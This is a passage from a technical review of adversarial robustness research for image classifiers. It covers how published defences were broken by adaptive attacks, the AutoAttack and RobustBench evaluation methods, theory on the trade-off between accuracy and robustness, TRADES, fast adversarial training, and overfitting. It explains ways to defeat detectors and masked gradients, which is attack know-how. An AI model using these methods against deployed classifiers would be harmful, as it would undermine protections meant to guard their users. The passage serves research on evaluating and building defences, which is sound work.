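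The checklist comes with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass all of them, and PGD training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, failed at least one. The worry that people would follow the checklist mechanically was justified.

### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

The advice had an effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. When the researchers wrote to the designers, all but one group replied, and those who replied accepted that the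 attacks worked.

None of this required new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it to fit their own defence. Others had stopped their attacks too early, or had maximised a quantity that could rise without the model making a mistake.

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately made gradients useless. In each layer, it kept only the largest outputs and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch a different set of units on and make the loss jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. They had checked for gradient masking with adversarial examples transferred from other networks, but these often fail against a network with different internal features. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over many nearby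 points, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the added component had destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and measuring how the class scores changed. Its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. PGD tends to make a network unusually confident in its wrong answer, while attacks that minimise the change to an image produce examples very close to the decision boundary, where a little noise alters the answer. The detector recognised these two patterns, but an adversarial example can have neither. Tramèr and colleagues made examples whose scores resembled those of natural images, and the detector caught none of them.

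A more complicated defence combined three networks, random sampling and a separate detector. In its designers' tests on MNIST, attacks with a budget of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy to zero, even though that budget lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the attacks were failing. They also found that the classifier mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could sometimes succeed by resubmitting the same image.

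The defeat of these thirteen defences shows that even reviewers at leading conferences could not tell a thorough adaptive test from an inadequate one. It does not prove that the ideas behind the defences are worthless, and the thirteen were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen. Researchers later learned much the same lesson about defences for language models.

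### AutoAttack

If every defence needs its own attack, comparing defences is slow and depends on the attacker's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a common minimum test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to change:

1. A version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss.
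2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, called the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which aims at particular wrong classes and looks for the smallest change that produces them.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Ordinary PGD needs tuning because the best step size varies from model to model, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. AutoAttack's version starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The second loss deals with the problem that had hidden the weakness of defensive distillation. For an image with correct label y, it is

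−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same. A network can't escape this attack merely by inflating its scores. Square Attack then provides a check on the other three, since it can succeed where gradients are useless.

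AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so designers can't weaken the test by accident, and two groups testing the same model should get nearly the same result. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

### How RobustBench admits and ranks models

RobustBench admits a model only if its gradients are not generally zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not run an optimisation process while classifying. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues explain that defences of these types mostly make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test for them is reliable. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if better tests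 appear.

Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained model so that the organisers can run the test themselves. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy. Outsiders can therefore lower a model's rank by finding a better attack. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a k-winners-take-all network, on which Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks.

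The CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 include these entries from RobustBench:

| Defence | Published | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | ICLR 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | ICCV 2019 | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | ICLR 2020 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Manifold regularisation | preprint, 2020 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
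| Clustering training | preprint, 2020 | 91.03% | 0.00% |

The last four have higher clean accuracy than PGD training but almost no robustness, and two of them had passed review at leading conferences. The result for PGD training is close to the 44.03% accuracy that remained under Gowal and colleagues' attack in MadryLab's CIFAR-10 challenge, which suggests that AutoAttack measures this kind of network well. Scores at the top of the leaderboard have since risen far above 44%, mostly through refinements of PGD training.

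### The limits of a fixed test

Once a test is public, designers can adjust a defence until it passes, whether or not they mean to. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, shows how this can make test results misleading even for the best models. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds a component that removes small variations in the network's internal values.

RobustBench lists a version of MeanSparse built on the network that now holds first place. That network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on its own. With MeanSparse added, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have been the highest on the leaderboard. Evaluators then ran an attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. MeanSparse also appeared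 to raise a second network's accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the tailored attack reduced it to 68.94%.

AutoAttack gave no warning that either result was unreliable. The original networks' scores are also only upper bounds, so these figures don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they leave no evidence that it helps.

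## Lost accuracy, added computation and uncovered attacks, 2018 to 2026

PGD training withstood years of attacks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Each training update also took about eight times as much computation, and the network learned to resist only the kind of change it had trained on.

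The loss of accuracy came as a surprise, because Goodfellow and colleagues had presented better accuracy on clean digits as a main benefit of adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the effect depends on the amount of data. With few training images, adversarial examples worked like extra data and raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. With the full training set they usually lowered it. These are the results for a fairly small CIFAR-10 network, with the same maximum-norm budget in training and testing:

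| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, half of each batch unaltered | Robust accuracy, half of each batch unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

The same network had 92.20% clean accuracy after ordinary training. Leaving half of each batch unaltered, as Kurakin and colleagues had done, recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness by nearly as much.

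A similar pattern appeared among networks without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, and the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues suspected that no training method could avoid some loss of accuracy, and they constructed a task in which they could prove it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

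With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy alone, a classifier should use the average and mostly ignore x₁.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can't change the sign of x₁ but can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shifts the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on that average is right only 0.1% of the time.

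Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this task faces a version of the same problem. If x₁ is right with probability p, then

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

The proof relies on the attack making the weak features look exactly as they would in an unaltered input of the opposite class. In 95% of attacked inputs, x₁ indicates the correct class and the weak features indicate the opposite one. The same combination appears in 5% of unaltered inputs of the opposite class, where x₁ is wrong and the weak features are correct. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so any answer it gives is wrong in one of them.

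A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of unaltered inputs, a fifth of the 5% where the evidence conflicts. Under attack, it can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the other 95%, or 19% of all inputs. If it made its errors on other inputs, its accuracy under attack would be even lower. More training data wouldn't help, since the limit applies even when the probabilities are known exactly.

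A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with a slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear SVM gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training produces the classifier that uses only x₁.

Results on real images were somewhat similar. When the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the attacker's budget. It also seemed to change which patterns deep networks used. The loss gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the picture, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

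### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

If photographs contain weak but useful patterns of this kind, a network should be able to learn from those patterns alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They defined a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image. For an image x with a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image to make y·f(x) as low as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

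The researchers chose a different class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so to a person the whole training set seemed wrongly labelled. The researchers then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

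| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, with classes grouped into broad animal types |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Images perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Images perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing, even though its accuracy is the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call every dog in the test set a cat. The correct answers must have come from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

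In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these patterns. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images produced networks with considerable robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the networks trained on them had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

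This also helps explain transfer. Networks trained separately on similar photographs should pick up many of the same fragile patterns, so an attacker who alters those patterns can fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the network used to perturb those images.

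Adversarial examples can have causes other than fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and taught new networks nothing useful. The experiments also do not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate one that is fragile.

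### Whether the loss is inevitable

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that photographs differ from the task with one reliable feature, because a person already classifies them both accurately and robustly. Researchers choose budgets so small that people don't notice the changes. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people don't rely on the fragile patterns. This may explain the loss of the last few points of accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation for a loss of eight points on pictures of cats and trucks.

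Raghunathan and colleagues instead attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when data are scarce and reduces it when they are plentiful. Both could be right, because concurrent theoretical work they discuss found that the gap can first grow and then shrink as data are added.

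They also showed how adding correct training examples can make a model worse. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 10. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many rules fit it, and the learning method picks the one with the smallest weights, y = x₃. Its average squared error is 1, because it ignores x₁.

If we add another correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with y = 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples give y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The weight of x₁ has improved, but x₂ now has a weight when it should have none. Because x₂ varies much more than x₁, the average squared error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A third example, (1, −1, 0) with y = 1, would determine both weights and reduce the error to zero. On this account, adversarial examples give the model true information about each training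 image, but too little to determine the rest of the rule.

Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary network to label a large set of unlabelled images, then trains a new network adversarially on all the images. They proved that, in linear regression without noise, this method never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and attacks do not increase its error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data.

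On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, the method raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network that used the same extra images reached 96.4% on clean images, so adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by about five points, down from about eight.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 0.2%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under attack to 73.9% and clean accuracy slightly, to 95.0%. One would expect this if the network learns something true about objects from rotated and shifted pictures of them.

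More recent work suggests that PGD training wastes some accuracy by treating all images alike. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the images that a network classified correctly but an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbations applied to these images during training barely affected robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for the other images removed much of the robustness.

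Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarially trained networks fit the hardest CIFAR-10 images only by memorising their labels. Removing hard images late in adversarial training raised robust accuracy by more than it raised clean accuracy in ordinary training. Both findings suggest that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but neither shows that it can recover all of it.

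### TRADES: choosing how much accuracy to give up

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave developers a way to control the trade-off. They began by dividing a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, for example, had a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so its boundary error was at least the difference, 41.5%.

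PGD training uses a single loss for both parts, the loss on the attacked image. The method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, separates them:

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for the unaltered image, and x′ can be any image within the budget. The formula has three parts:

- L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and keeping it low preserves clean accuracy.
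- max L(f(x), f(x′)) measures how far an attacker can move the network's output away from its own output on the unaltered image. It doesn't use the correct label, so it pushes decision boundaries away from the data whether or not the network's answer is right.
- β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second loss counts.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The second loss is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.551. With β = 6, the total is 0.105 + 6 × 0.551 = 3.41. Without an attack, the second loss would be −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, and the total would be 2.06. The attack therefore accounts for about 40% of the 3.41.

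TRADES uses PGD to search for x′, but adds a little random noise to x before the first step. Without the noise, PGD would start at x′ = x, where the second loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the search would never move.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a ResNet-18 network, with CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
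| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of accuracy gained under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and adds 18 under attack, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 5 and adds only 6 under attack. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same changes in β cause almost no loss of clean accuracy.

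On RobustBench, TRADES with a larger network and β = 6 scores 84.92% on clean images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 87.14% and 44.04%, so TRADES is about two points less accurate on clean images but nine points more robust. The method won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. It still needs careful testing, because *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that later researchers found TRADES can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

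### The loss across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would have achieved after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled this gap for 186 models on RobustBench. The comparison includes CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points:

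| Dataset and budget | Models | Loss against a matched network | Loss, exact matches only | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) | 29.47 |

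The comparison with matched networks is the most informative, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs or far more data. But Bunzel found matches for only 184 models, and 94 of those are proxies. For example, there was no published result for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, a very large network popular in robustness research, so Bunzel used the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Without the proxies, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is 3.5 points smaller, but only ten models remain and they may not be typical.

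The averages probably understate how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. About a quarter of the CIFAR models under the maximum norm trained on additional real images, which should have raised their clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 group also includes a few defences, such as clustering training, that kept high clean accuracy but had almost no robustness when tested.

Only two of the models were more accurate on clean images than their matched networks, both by about 0.4 points. But the loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2020 had an average clean accuracy of 84.56%, compared with 91.42% for those published in 2024, and on ImageNet the average rose from 60.25% to 77.35%. Larger networks and training sets account for much of the progress.

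Combining networks also helps. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an accurate ordinary one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. One of the best single networks, trained on 50 million synthetic images, has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gains about two points on clean images and loses about one under attack, a much better trade-off than adjusting β in TRADES would give.

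### Free and fast training

In ordinary training, each update needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient with respect to the parameters. PGD training with K steps needs K pairs of passes to build the adversarial examples and one more to update the parameters. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, which makes 8 pairs per update, and 40 steps on MNIST, which makes 41. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

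Shafahi and colleagues removed most of this cost in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). A single backward pass can produce the gradient with respect to both the parameters and the input, but PGD training throws one of them away each time. Free training uses both:

```
δ ← 0
for each batch of training examples:
    repeat N times:
        compute the loss at x + δ, and both gradients in one backward pass
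        θ ← θ − η · gradient with respect to the parameters
        δ ← δ + ε · sign(gradient with respect to the input)
        δ ← δ with every entry cut back to [−ε, ε]
```

The perturbation improves over the N repetitions, and each repetition also updates the network. The final perturbation from one batch becomes the starting point for the next. To keep total computation the same as in ordinary training, the developer divides the number of passes through the data by N. With N = 8, 25 passes take as much computation as 200 ordinary ones.

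The method is called "free" because it adds almost no computation to an ordinary training run of the same length, but that run can still be long. Wong and colleagues report in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that free training still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training could take minutes, and two days on ImageNet, where ordinary training could take hours.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) suggested that free training worked mainly because each attack started from an existing perturbation rather than from the clean image. If so, repeating each batch was unnecessary. The paper's method returns to FGSM but starts its single gradient step from a random perturbation within the budget. This fast training needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per update instead of eight.

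The idea closely resembles R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues had tried for training without success. But fast training produces more varied examples, because it starts anywhere within the budget and takes a full-sized gradient step before cutting the result back to the permitted range.

RobustBench gives these results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
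|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Free | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.11% | 41.47% |
| Fast | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% |

Free training lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy compared with PGD training on the same type of network. Fast training came within a point of PGD training on a much smaller network, so the table doesn't show which of the two less compute-intensive methods is better.

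The comparison also makes both methods look better than they are, because they matched a PGD network from 2017, and developers later learned to train such networks better. A ResNet-50 network from a software library released in 2019 has 87.03% clean accuracy and 49.25% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Fast training can fail suddenly. For many passes through the data, the network's accuracy under PGD rises as expected. Then, often within a single pass, it falls to nearly zero, while accuracy on the one-step examples used in training stays high or even rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. A developer who watched only the training figures would think that all was well. (It differs from robust overfitting, a slower decline that also affects PGD training.)

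The cause appears to be the same sharply curved loss that Tramèr and colleagues had found to cause gradient masking in earlier one-step training. A random start makes such a loss harder for the network to learn, but the network can still learn it, especially with large perturbation budgets or long training.

The simplest remedy is to run PGD on a few images at regular intervals and stop training when accuracy on them drops. This saves the last good version of the network but prevents any further improvement. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes variants that use PGD training instead of stopping. One starts with fast training and finishes with PGD, while another switches to PGD briefly whenever the network begins to fail. Both still avoid much of the extra computation of full PGD training, since most updates use one-step examples.

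Other remedies change the starting point of the attack. In their survey, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, describe methods that save the perturbation found for each image and start from it the next time that image comes up:

δ_new = δ_old + α sign(∇L(θ, x + δ_old, y))

An attack can take one step per pass through the data and build up over many passes, a little like PGD spread over all of training. The developer has to store a perturbation for every image, which takes as much memory as the dataset.

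A third approach penalises curvature directly. It compares the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random nearby point and adds a penalty when they point in different directions, so that a single step remains reliable. A PreActResNet-18 network trained this way has 43.93% robust accuracy on RobustBench, slightly above the 43.21% of plain fast training, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Computing the penalty takes extra passes, which use up part of the time that single-step training saves.

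Researchers are still working on catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and colleagues list it among the four main challenges for adversarial training. *SORA* (2026), which proposes another fast method, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to test whether newer methods overcome the problem.

### Perturbations outside the training set

A network trained against one kind of perturbation may not resist another. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by half its full range. That is about 16 times as much as a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows, so training with the maximum-norm budget never includes such a change. The problem had already appeared in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which withstood maximum-norm attacks but turned out to be fragile under Euclidean ones.

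The task that Tsipras and colleagues devised illustrates the conflict. A second, hypothetical attacker might be allowed to change only one feature, but by as much as 2. This attacker could turn x₁ from +1 to −1, but could shift the average of the 10,000 weak features by only 0.0002.

| Classifier | Accuracy when every feature may move by 0.06 | Accuracy when one feature may move by 2 |
|---|---|---|
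| Uses only the reliable feature | 95% | 0% |
| Averages the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Adversarial training against the first attacker produces the classifier in the top row, which has no defense against the second attacker. In this case, adversarial training makes the model less secure than ordinary training would.

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that such a conflict is unavoidable in a similar setting, and found the same pattern in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on several kinds of perturbation at once, but none resisted each kind as well as a network trained on that kind alone. On MNIST, training against three norms together gave only about 50% accuracy, because the networks learned to mask their gradients.

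Training on several kinds of perturbation at once also multiplies the computation required. A developer who runs a 7-step attack under each of three norms and trains on the most damaging result needs at least 22 pairs of forward and backward passes per update, compared with 8 for a single norm.

Defended models also do poorly in broader tests. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 of them against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even though newer ones had improved on average. The strongest settings may partly explain this, since every classifier fails if the attacker can change the input enough. But Talluri also reports that leading models' worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below their average, which matters because an attacker who can choose will aim for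 the worst case.

Developers can also add new attacks to the training as they appear. According to Talluri, a 2025 study of this approach tested more than 100 combinations of attacks. Its training method penalised large changes in the network's class scores, which helped the network stay robust to earlier attacks while learning to resist new ones. But the method doesn't guarantee protection against kinds of attack the developers haven't yet included.

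## More data and larger models, 2018 to 2026

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only about half of the test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, though plenty for ordinary accuracy, were too few for robustness.

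They analysed an artificial task with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, and each example has d features, where feature i is normally distributed with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ. The learner isn't given θ, whose entries have a typical size of 1. A simple method is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A classifier trained on one example is then over 99.9% accurate on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can lower the score for the correct class by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

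| Training examples | Average score for the correct class | Attacker's cut | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | 92% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | over 99.9% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels out on an unaltered input, but an attacker can exploit every weight, including the meaningless ones. More examples average out the noise, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

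Four examples are enough here, but tasks with more features need more examples. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, which keeps the ordinary task learnable from one example. Robustness then requires a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, so a task with 100 times as many features needs about ten times as many examples.

They also proved that no learning method can do much better, however much computation it uses. After seeing a few noisy examples, a learner can form only a cautious estimate of θ, with small entries. If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for this task, but finding it takes more data. This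 differs from the task that Tsipras and colleagues devised, where extra data could not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

The theorem gives no estimate of how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need, but Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As they added training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

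### Robust overfitting

A network with too little data can also get worse the longer it trains. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned reduction in the size of the training steps. It then fell to 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

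| Dataset and maximum-norm budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Ordinary image classifiers seldom decline like this as training continues, so developers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues tried larger networks, smoother reductions in step size, penalties on the weights and several ways of altering the training images. None of these alone worked better than early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from before the decline.

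This finding cast doubt on several years of reported progress. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, which had made it seem clearly better than PGD training, came from a version of the network saved before training finished. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it reached only 49.4%. PGD training with early stopping matched the best TRADES result. Both results are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best version of the network by its score on the test images instead of using a separate set.

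### Extra photographs without labels

Early stopping limits the damage from having too little data, while adding data addresses the cause. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) argued that the extra images don't need human labels. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image, and a developer can train for that without knowing the right answer. Carmon and colleagues proved that in Schmidt and colleagues' task, unlabelled examples can replace most of the labelled ones, and the total number of examples needed grows by only a constant factor.

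For CIFAR-10, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (2019) used 500,000 extra unlabeled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. It combined the TRADES loss with robust self-training, in which an ordinary network supplies the missing labels. The resulting network withstood the best attacks of the time on 62.5% of test images, a figure AutoAttack later lowered to 59.53%. An ordinary network trained on the same pictures scored 0% under attack, so the extra pictures improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

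SVHN's 531,000 extra images come with correct labels, so researchers could test directly how much labels matter. Replacing these labels with a network's guesses lowered robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. Irrelevant images do more harm. In the artificial task, if only half the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples.

### Perturbing and averaging the weights

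Other researchers tried to get more out of the original 50,000 photographs. In 2020 Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the network's parameters as well as its inputs. At each update, the method shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours parameters that still work after small changes, because such parameters are less likely to depend on chance patterns in the training data.

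On RobustBench, the method scores 56.17% without extra images, three points more than TRADES with the same type of network. With extra photographs it scores 60.04%, only half a point more than Carmon and colleagues' network of the same design. The gain probably shrank because the method and the extra data reduce the same overfitting.

Weight averaging is simpler. After each training step, the developer updates a running average of the parameters, for example

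θ_avg ← 0.995 θ_avg + 0.005 θ

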